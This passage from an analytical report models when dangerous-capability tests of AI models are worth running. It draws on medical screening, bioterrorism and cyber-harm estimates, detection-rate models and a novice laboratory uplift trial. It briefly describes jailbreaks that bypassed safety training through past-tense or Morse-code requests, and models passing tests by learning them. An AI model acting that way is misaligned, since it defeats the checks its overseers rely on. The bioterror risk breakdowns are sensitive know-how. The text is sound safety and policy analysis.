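With the invented values, this is $210 million − $38 million − $2 million − $50 million, or $120 million. The test changes the decision about one time in ten, and nearly three-quarters of those changes are false alarms. The test is still worth its cost because safeguards on a dangerous model save $7.5 billion after their cost, far more than the $0.5 billion wasted when the model is harmless.

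Break-even analysis works here too, with q as the unknown:

break-even q = (f·a·K + C + D) ÷ (s·a·(m·H − K) + f·a·K)

which is about 2.2 percent. A developer who thinks the model is less likely than that to be dangerous should skip this test, if the other values are right.

The barrier equation would give a much higher answer. The expected loss without the test is q·H, or $500 million. The test and safeguards together remove a fraction s·a·m of that loss, about 45 percent, or $224 million. Subtracting the $2 million cost of the test leaves $222 million. The result is $102 million higher because the barrier equation omits the costs of the delay ($50 million), the safeguards that follow false alarms ($38 million) and the safeguards that follow correct flags ($14 million).

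The formula makes two important simplifications. One is that the developer is equally likely to act on correct and false flags, when a review of the results might catch some of the false ones. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which experts study the results before anyone decides on deployment. If such a review raised the chance of acting on a correct flag to 0.9 and lowered the chance of acting on a false one to 0.4, the net benefit would rise to about $165 million, before subtracting the cost of the review.

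The formula also treats s and f as fixed, although both depend on the score at which testers choose to flag a model. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, Wilson and Jungner's 1968 report for the World Health Organization, gives a medical example in which 20 people out of 100 have anaemia. A blood test with a strict cut-off finds 15 of them and wrongly flags 2 of the 80 healthy people. A looser cut-off finds 19 but wrongly flags 10.

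If an AI test offered the same choice, the looser cut-off would be worth $22 million more than the strict one at a q of 5 percent. At a q of 2 percent, the strict cut-off would be worth $15 million more, because there would be fewer dangerous models to catch and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating sensitivity and the false alarm rate as fixed leads to too little testing. A tester who can move the cut-off can get some use out of a test that would be worthless with a fixed one.

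### When safeguards are the default

Some developers add protections first and finish testing later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with its stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, without having determined that the model needed them. It said it would keep testing and might remove them if the model turned out to be below the capability threshold. Earlier tests influenced this decision, because the model did so much better than its predecessor on key evaluations that Anthropic could not rule out the need for the protections.

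With this default, a flag changes nothing, because the safeguards are already on. The test pays by showing when the developer can drop them. It saves K when a harmless model passes, and loses m·H − K when a dangerous model passes by mistake:

net benefit = (1 − q)·(1 − f)·a·K − q·(1 − s)·a·(m·H − K) − C − D

Here, a is the chance that the developer acts on a pass. It could be higher than the chance of acting on a flag, since dropping safeguards saves money. Keeping a at 0.8 gives $342 million − $90 million − $52 million, or $200 million.

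The second figure for the same test on the same model is $80 million higher because the two figures use different starting points, as the expected cost of each policy shows.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No test, no safeguards | $500 million |
| No test, safeguards on | $600 million |
| Test, with no safeguards as the default | $380 million |
| Test, with safeguards as the default | $400 million |

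Without a test, the developer's better policy is to release the model without safeguards, which costs $500 million. Compared with that, the test saves $120 million if release without safeguards is the developer's default, and $100 million if its default is the more expensive policy. The test appears to save $200 million under the more expensive default, but the developer could have saved half of that by switching policies without a test. The savings under the two defaults differ by $20 million because the developer ignores a fifth of the results and keeps its default in those cases. If it acted on every result, the test would save the same amount under either default.

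Decision analysts measure the benefit of a test as the value of information, which is how much better a decision maker can expect to do with the test result than by making the best choice without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the version measured in expected dollars to Robert Schlaifer's work in 1959. Later writers measured it for risk-averse people as the gain in expected utility, or as the most a person should pay for the information.

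Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that defining the value of information as the change in expected value before and after learning something can be misleading. In the example, a flag raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 5 to 27 percent, and the expected cost of releasing it without safeguards from $500 million to $2.7 billion. The developer's prospects look much worse after the flag, but the information is valuable because adding safeguards now reduces the expected cost to about $1 billion, a saving of roughly $1.65 billion. A pass is worth nothing here because the developer releases the model as planned. Flags occur 13 percent of the time, so the test is worth $215 million before its costs, or $172 million if the developer ignores a fifth of the flags.

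No test can be worth more than a perfect one. A lecture in the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* compares perfect information to advice from a clairvoyant who is always right. For this model, such advice would be worth q·(m·H − K), or $375 million. A test that costs more than that, including the cost of delay, is not worth running.

The better default depends on q. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, gives a formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor who cannot test should treat. It is the cost of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of treating a sick one. For an AI model, the cost is K and the benefit is m·H − K, so the formula simplifies to K ÷ (m·H), or 6.25 percent in the example. At the higher q of 10 percent, safeguards would be the better default, and the test would be worth $92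 million measured against them. Measuring it against an unprotected release would still give $332 million, more than three times the correct value.

Researchers who evaluate medical classifiers guard against this error by comparing each classifier with two alternatives, treating everyone and treating no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which covers screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as useful only if it beats both.

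Starting with safeguards also lets the developer release the model first and finish testing later. That would remove the $50 million cost of delay and lower the expected cost from $400 million to about $350 million, less than for any policy in the table. The true saving would be slightly smaller, because the developer would be paying for safeguards while the tests continued. With these invented figures, it is best to finish the test after release, provided the safeguards work as well as the developer believes, since they would be protecting the public in the meantime.

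### When a test is worth nothing

A test has no value if every possible result would lead to the same decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a man with typical angina, chest pain that comes on with exertion. He has a 90 percent chance of coronary artery disease before any test. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 98 percent and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent. Most physicians would treat him even at 76 percent, so the test makes no difference to his care.

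Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this into a rule. A doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above an upper one, and test only in between. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, write out both thresholds for a free and harmless test. In the symbols used here, they are

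lower threshold = f·K ÷ (f·K + s·(m·H − K))

upper threshold = (1 − f)·K ÷ ((1 − f)·K + (1 − s)·(m·H − K))

With the invented values, the two thresholds are 0.9 and 16.7 percent. Below the first, even a flagged model is probably too safe to justify the cost of safeguards, and above the second, even a model that passes is dangerous enough to need them. If the test and the delay cost $52 million and the developer ignores a fifth of the results, the useful range narrows to between 2.2 and 14.3 percent.

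A developer inside that range could still waste its money if it would not act on a flag. In *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, Merrick and McLay (2010) found this problem at US ports, which screen shipping containers for radioactive material. They assumed that the monitors catch 80 percent of real threats and give false alarms on 2.5 percent of other containers, mostly because of naturally radioactive goods such as ceramic tiles. They put the chance that a container holds a threat at one in 2 billion.

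With threats that rare, the monitors would sound about 250 million false alarms for every four real ones. Even after an alarm, letting a container through costs only about $320 in expected attack losses, while inspecting it costs $600. Ignoring the alarm is cheaper, so the screening isn't worth $6 a container unless it has some other benefit.

Screening the container again doesn't help much, because tiles that set off one monitor will probably set off the next. Merrick and McLay found that even five alarms in a row would not justify an inspection. AI developers could waste money in the same way by adding tests that share the faults of their existing tests.

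In the container example, ignoring alarms is sensible. A developer may also ignore a flag because others would suffer most of the harm. If it expected to bear only a tenth of H, through lawsuits and lost business, adding safeguards after a flag would save it about $215 million but cost it $500 million. Acting on the flag would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. A legal duty to act on flags, or a large enough penalty for ignoring them, could give the test value it would otherwise lack.

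Decision makers may also want more certainty than the calculation requires. In the tuberculosis research that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculated thresholds for treatment were around 2 to 3 percent, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose chance of having the disease was below 20 to 50 percent. This may be because doctors feel worse about a death from unnecessary treatment than about one from untreated disease. AI developers may not think this way. But a developer who wanted to be at least 50 percent sure that a model was dangerous would ignore every flag in the invented example, where a flag brings the probability to only 27 percent.

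For these reasons, Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to find out which decisions depend on a test before they build it. They also want everyone to agree on the capability threshold at the design stage, so that nobody argues about it after seeing the result. This should raise *a*, though a company can still break its own rule.

Acting on a result also has to do some good. Wilson and Jungner call the ability to treat what is found "perhaps the most important" of their ten principles for screening. They cite lung cancer, where at least one survey had found that patients whose tumours showed up early on a mass X-ray did little better than those who saw a doctor because of symptoms. Andermann and colleagues, in *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, reviewed more than 50 lists of screening criteria from the 40 years after Wilson and Jungner's and found that most of the criteria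 overlapped with the original ten.

If no safeguard works against a particular danger, m is zero and safeguards cannot make the test worthwhile. The developer can still withhold the model. That removes all of H, so m becomes 1, but K becomes the full value the model would have had for the developer and its users. In the example, withholding a flagged model is better than releasing it without safeguards only if that value is below $2.7 billion.

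Finally, a test is worthless if everyone already knows what the result will be. This can happen with routine cyber benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models. If such a benchmark flags every model, s and f are both 1, and a flag doesn't change the probability of danger. The same test may have been valuable a few years earlier.

### Benefits outside the formula

The formula covers one decision about one model, so it leaves out any effect a test has before the result arrives or on people other than the developer. Merrick and McLay found that such effects could reverse their conclusion. Container screening would be worth its cost if smugglers were at least 60 percent more likely to use containers when nobody screened them. All of the benefit would come from deterrence, because inspectors would still ignore the alarms. That benefit seems fragile, since a smuggler who learned that nobody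 opens the containers would not be deterred.

Testing might deter careless development in a similar way. A developer who expects an outside evaluator to examine a model may take more care to keep dangerous material out of its training data. If this reduced q from 5 to 4 percent, the net benefit of the test in the example would rise from $120 million to about $178 million, minus the cost of the extra care. This effect would occur only if the developer expected the test to have consequences.

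A test can also warn defenders. If it shows that a model is good at finding security flaws, software companies can look for those flaws and fix them before attackers get the same help. This works even if the developer ignores the result, as long as somebody tells the defenders. The warning can also be useful when the first dangerous model is kept out of attackers' reach, because other developers may soon build one like it.

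Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing mainly as this kind of early warning. In their model, the most severe capability that the tests detect is a lower bound on how dangerous AI systems have become. Gaps in the tests make this estimate too low and delay the discovery that a system has crossed a threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current limit of AI capabilities and tests for more severe dangers that may come later.

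Bova and colleagues also mention goals that their model leaves out, such as learning why systems become dangerous and studying ways to reduce the danger. Published results could help other developers, insurers and regulators estimate q for similar models, so one test could improve many decisions. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

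### False reassurance

When the default is release without safeguards, the formula assigns no cost to a dangerous model that passes, because the developer would have released it anyway. This is true only if the pass doesn't make anyone less careful. If the developer cuts back its monitoring, or a hospital connects the model to systems it would otherwise have kept separate, the test has made things worse.

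A pass justifies some reassurance. In the invented example, it lowers the probability of danger from 5 to 1.7 percent. But people are mistaken if they treat 1.7 percent as zero, or take a pass on one danger as evidence about others.

Medicine offers some evidence of this. In *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, an interview study, patients often attributed a delay in seeking help to reassurance from an earlier all-clear, sometimes years before. By contrast, focus group participants in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought that a negative result might lead people to watch their symptoms for a while, but expected that they would still see a doctor themselves if the symptoms persisted. Those predictions about their own behaviour may be too optimistic. Neither study measured how much harm such delays cause.

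People can easily read AI test results too broadly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating a result that is valid in a narrow setting as evidence of broader safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test. The sample must be large enough to detect differences that matter for safety. The test inputs must represent what the model will meet in use. Good performance must also extend beyond the particular questions in the test, so that a model cannot pass just by learning how to pass that test.

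Models often fail the last condition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The Singapore Consensus describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after the system's release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

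The formula can include false reassurance as a cost of q·(1 − s)·R, where R is the additional loss when people relax their precautions around a dangerous model that has passed. With a sensitivity of 0.7, R would have to reach $8 billion, or 80 percent of H, to cancel the $120 million net benefit. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the net benefit before subtracting this cost would be $60 million, and more of the dangerous models would pass, so an R of $2.4 billion would cancel it.

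## Estimating the harm a dangerous model would add

The last section's example used an invented figure of $10 billion for the added loss H. No test produces such a figure directly. A test might show that a model raises the share of novices who can finish a laboratory task by 10 percentage points, or that it solves 60 percent of a set of hacking problems. To turn such a result into an expected loss, someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, then subtract the damage they would have done without the model.

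*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure for estimating this harm. The analyst picks a scenario, breaks it into factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and estimates each factor for a world where attackers make little or no use of AI. The analyst then chooses test results that bear on those factors, and experts judge how much a given result would change the estimates. A simulation combines the experts' estimates, including their uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

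### A lone attacker and an engineered virus

Righetti (2025) does this kind of calculation for one biological threat in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. In the scenario, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti leaves out anthrax, larger groups and state weapons programmes, so the result covers only part of the biological risk.

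The calculation multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people × share able to make the virus × share who get past other obstacles × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first four differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. Where the table has two figures, the second is Righetti's estimate for a future in which AI gives substantial help.

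| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Able to get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Without AI, for example, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 biology PhDs who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of an attack from this group is about 0.6% a year.

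The number of people is the easiest input to estimate. Righetti starts with US data on degrees and wealth and scales them up to the world.

The share able to make a virus is much less certain. Some experts told Righetti that even a biology PhD would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. Success also depends on how long attackers persist. Using past terrorist plots and a survey, Righetti estimates that about half the attackers give up each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8 percent a year. Most of the science graduates who succeed without AI would therefore be unusually persistent.

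The third row covers obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti's summary tables label it the share of attackers caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 45 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent for individuals acting alone. People who can make a virus are probably also better than most at planning, so Righetti adjusts for the correlation between success inside and outside the laboratory.

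Hardly any data exist on how many people would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti counted about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried if they had been able to. Righetti also looked at attempts to assassinate US presidents, which occur at a rate of slightly under 0.1 per million people a year. The estimate for science graduates is 0.03 per million, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Intelligence agencies may know more, but a capability test can't narrow this range because it measures ability, not how many people would try.

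The last two numbers are the same for all three groups. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 40 percent. This estimate relies heavily on private conversations with experts, which outsiders can't check. The average death toll, 2.5 million, comes from the record of natural epidemics.

### How the estimate reaches $100 billion

Two hypothetical test results define the AI scenario. In the first, science graduates in a randomised trial have three months to produce a virus about as complex as influenza, and the success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the latest AI than without it. In the second, science graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

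Righetti estimates that if AI reaches both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Following US government practice, Righetti values each of the additional 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million, which puts the added harm at roughly $100 billion a year.

| | Without AI help (90% range) | With AI help (90% range) |
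|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti estimates the added harm at $10 billion to $1 trillion. In a worse scenario, where AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, the additional deaths rise to 50,000 a year, a loss valued at about $440 billion.

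The trial result accounts for only about a third of the increase. Multiplying the figures in the first table reproduces the 0.15 percent probability without AI and gives 1.1 percent with it. If AI changed only what the trial measures, the science graduates' success rate in the laboratory, the probability would rise to just under 0.5 percent. The other two-thirds of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups, and that twice as many people without biology PhDs would try once success looked more likely. These assumptions are plausible, but even a perfectly run trial would not show a developer whether more people would try.

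Righetti may also have overestimated how much AI would help real attackers. Most of the trial's volunteers would presumably keep going for the full three months, because they would have money, equipment and a reward for succeeding. Righetti estimates that only about a third of real attackers would keep going, but adds the full 10 points to the success rate of all science graduates who try. Adding a third of that instead would lower the probability with AI from 1.1 to about 0.7 percent. This correction could be too large, because attackers who kept going for a year might gain more than 10 points, and more of them might continue with AI help.

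Another error, in the opposite direction, makes the estimate too low. An epidemic with a 0.15 percent annual probability and an average toll of 2.5 million means about 3,800 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. The reported figures appear to be medians, the middle results of many simulated runs. An expected loss is a mean, and a few very deadly epidemics pull the mean above the median. Multiplying the figures in the table gives about 24,000 additional deaths, valued at more than $200 billion.

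The value placed on a life matters as much as either correction, and choosing it is an ethical decision that further testing won't settle. Most victims of a global epidemic would live outside the United States, in countries where people can't afford to pay as much to reduce their risk of death. Righetti lists alternatives to the US figure, including $3 million, based partly on data from poorer countries, and $1.3 million, which scales the value with income. At these values, the same 12,000 deaths would come to $36 billion or about $16 billion.

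### What other forecasters expect

Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed Righetti's draft and made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the annual probability rising from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent and the expected number of deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. At Righetti's value per death, that increase in deaths would amount to about $50 billion a year. Their estimates of deaths with AI help ranged from 550 to 250,000.

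For the six experts alone, the median estimate of the probability tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but the median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Because each figure is a separate median, the figures may not be consistent with each other, and subtracting one from another to get H is risky. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, which may explain part of the agreement.

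A larger survey avoided that problem because its respondents answered before Righetti's estimates were available to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters of the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

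The survey used a higher death toll than Righetti's 10,000, which should make its probabilities lower. But it also counted accidents and attacks by larger groups, which should make them higher. The survey's fivefold increase and Righetti's sevenfold increase are therefore easier to compare than the probabilities themselves.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, GovAI's summary of the study, the researchers then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold, though some experts might have revised their view of the test instead.

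The experts may have misread the test. When the survey asked about AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. The figure for AI that did well on written questions was higher, at 1.5 percent, although that is much weaker evidence of danger. The gap is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the experts had no firm idea how a test score translates into risk.

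The survey also gives a rare estimate of what safeguards achieve. The experts lowered their estimate from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent, assuming that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove nearly 90 percent of the risk AI had added, compared with the 80 percent assumed in the last section's example. But a developer can't make DNA companies screen their customers, so its own safeguards would remove less than the survey's figure.

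### Cyber attacks, where there are more data

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so an analyst can start from real incidents instead of imagining the first one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected annual harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The estimate of added harm is the expected harm from attackers with AI minus the expected harm from attackers without it, summed over all types of attack. This total is then multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and less than 1 for restricted access. It may be above 1 for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove its safeguards.

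An attacker usually has to complete several steps, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each one. In an invented example, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, each attempt takes four steps, each step has a 50 percent chance of success, and a successful attempt costs the victim $1 million. Then 6.25 percent of attempts succeed, causing $625 million in damage a year. If AI raises the chance of completing one step to 60 percent, the annual damage grows by $125 million. If it does this for all four steps, the damage grows by about $670 million, more than five times as much. A developer that tests each skill separately and finds a small improvement in each could easily underestimate the total.

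Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply a similar calculation to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They link each factor to one of two benchmarks, either Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change as AI solved harder tasks. Each expert gave 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

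In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected harm. The harm from amateur phishing increased the most, because AI could already research targets and write them personalised emails. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages independently of any effect AI had on the attacks.

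Where human and simulated experts answered the same questions, they mostly agreed about probabilities. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, which the simulated experts estimated at up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the humans predicted an increase in total harm more than ten times larger than the simulated experts did. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates to check against.

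Even the baseline is disputed. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime, including spending on defence, costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's figure for 2024 is only $16.6 billion, because it covers only losses reported to that agency. An added loss of $10 billion, the H in the earlier example, would be a 2 percent increase over the global estimate but a 60 percent increase over the FBI figure. A developer who used the FBI figure as the baseline would conclude that a model was very unlikely to cause that much added harm.

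Victims often keep cyberattacks quiet, and attackers rarely reveal their failures, so there is little information on how often each step of an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues leave out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt AI faster, so their estimates of added harm will be too high if defenders catch up. Cyber risk models have better data on existing harm than biological ones, but their estimates of the harm AI adds still depend mostly on judgement.

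### Only harm beyond existing tools counts

H compares releasing a model with not releasing it, so it excludes attacks that people would have carried out with a search engine, a textbook or an older model. In Righetti's AI scenario, 2,000 of the 14,000 expected deaths would happen anyway. Righetti also concentrates on novices because well-resourced groups and some experts may already be able to make a dangerous virus, in which case AI would add little to their capability.

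A benchmark score can't separate the harm a model would add from the harm already possible without it, because a benchmark has no comparison group. A model might correctly answer every question about a dangerous procedure when all the answers are already online. An uplift trial directly measures the difference between how people perform with and without the model, at least for the task in the trial.

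The estimate depends on what counts as an existing tool. In Righetti's hypothetical trial, the comparison group has the internet and AI systems of roughly 2023 quality. Murray and colleagues' baseline assumes AI that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task they consider. Both calculations estimate the harm from several years of AI progress. A developer deciding on a release in late 2026 needs to know how much its model adds to the ones attackers can already use. If earlier models had raised science graduates' success rate from 1 to 9 percent and a new one raised it to 11, the new model would account for 2 of the 10 percentage points. Attributing the full $100 billion to every new release would count the same deaths many times.

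The $100 billion is also a yearly figure, while H covers all the harm that follows from a release. If attackers would have gotten an equally capable model six months later anyway, the release would add about six months of harm, or $50 billion.

If each developer compares its model with its competitors' latest, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework takes other developers' behaviour into account in this way, and they propose common minimum thresholds partly to stop companies from matching each other's weakest standards. For a single release decision, comparing the model with existing tools is still correct. But a regulator setting rules for the whole industry should look at the combined effect of all the models, because those rules could change what every developer releases.

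### Objections to putting a number on it

Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology and decided that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold, so they use the exercise to identify what evidence is missing. The historical record also supports the sceptics. According to one review that Righetti cites, biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic.

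Sceptics also doubt that knowledge from AI will transfer to the laboratory. Much of the work depends on skills that people learn by hand, and some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out such procedures even under supervision. Others answered that many of the best-known examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, that the methods have become simpler since, and that some beginners learn quickly. One of the reviewers did not expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another thought its effect could be stronger than most people believed.

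Laboratory trials with novices can settle part of this argument. Murray and colleagues accept that such trials would be better evidence than experts' interpretations of benchmark scores, and that no objective data connect those scores to real attacks. But they point out that trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can realistically simulate one state spying on another. Trials also can't test models that don't exist yet.

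The modellers mainly reply that people can use explicit numbers to see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may have very different probabilities in mind. Using Righetti's calculation, they could find that they agree about the laboratory work but differ a hundredfold on how many people would try. Murray and colleagues add that the nuclear power and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods for estimating risk.

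This is a good argument for publishing the estimates, but a weaker one for basing spending on them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. However, thin evidence doesn't show that the risk is small. The surveyed experts expected AI to match the virologists much later than it did.

### How a larger loss changes the value of a test

A larger H makes a test more valuable only up to a point. In the earlier example, with H at $10 billion, a test that caught 70 percent of dangerous models could improve the decision if the model's chance of being dangerous was between 0.9 and 16.7 percent. If H is $100 billion and everything else stays the same, the range shifts to 0.09 to 1.9 percent.

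The model in the example had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, which is now above the range. A pass would lower that to 1.7 percent, but with so much at stake, safeguards are worth their $500 million cost whenever the chance is above about 0.6 percent. The developer should add them whatever the test shows, so the result has no value for this decision. A pass would justify leaving the safeguards off only if the test caught at least about 90 percent of dangerous models.

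## How often tests catch a dangerous model and change a decision

Nobody knows how close any existing test comes to catching 90 percent of dangerous models. Doctors can check a blood test's results against which patients later turn out to have the disease. AI developers can rarely check their tests this way, because a dangerous model may never reach anyone who would misuse it, and safeguards may prevent the harm that would have confirmed the test result. The evidence on sensitivity, false alarms and response is therefore indirect.

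### A model of late detection

Bova and colleagues analyze how imperfect tests distort testers' estimates of how dangerous a model is. They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A test for a level above the model's true level always comes back negative, while a test for a lower level may come back positive or miss the danger. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test comes back positive.

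How far this estimate falls short of the truth depends on a sensitivity function, r(y), which is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y:

chance that the estimate is x or lower = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

The integral runs from x up to the model's true level. If the sensitivity is the same everywhere, at k per unit of danger, then

chance of missing a crossed threshold = e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

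Bova and colleagues' examples correspond to a k of 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weaker ones, with the threshold at level 5. With the good tests, the estimate settles about half a unit below the true danger level. If danger rises by one unit per period, testers notice that it has crossed the threshold half a period late on average. With the weaker tests, the estimate settles 2 units too low, the average delay is 1.5 periods, and there is an 8 percent chance that testers still haven't noticed when danger reaches the top of the scale.

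These results assume that the tests cover the whole scale. If testers run short of resources and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance that testers never notice the danger rises to about 40 percent with the weaker tests. With the good tests it stays around 10 percent, because they will probably catch the model between levels 5 and 6. Competition could create such a gap. In one simulation, developers pay for new tests early and then cut back, and the tests measure the danger well until just past the threshold, where they suddenly fail.

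The formula also implies that a test's sensitivity depends on how far a model is past the threshold. The good tests have an 86 percent chance of detecting a model one unit past it, and the weaker tests have a 39 percent chance. For a model a tenth of a unit past it, the chances are 18 and 5 percent. A developer that releases small upgrades every few months will often be testing models close to the threshold, where misses are most likely. The dangerous models missed there may be the least harmful ones. But if the developer clears each new model by comparing it with an older one it judged safe, a missed model would become the baseline for clearing later ones.

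Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. They considered deriving sensitivities from published evaluations but found it hard, because evaluators report measures such as the percentage of tasks a model completed, which doesn't translate into a detection rate. They also assume no false alarms, which makes extra testing look better than it is because it leaves out the cost of safeguards triggered by harmless models.

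### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about a real test comes from a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

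Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

In the AI group, 5.2 percent of people did so (4 of 77), compared with 6.6 percent (5 of 76) of those without AI. A gap that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69 percent compared with 55 percent, and succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.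 They chose this pooled analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, is the closest we have to a measured sensitivity for any of these tests. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. But so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

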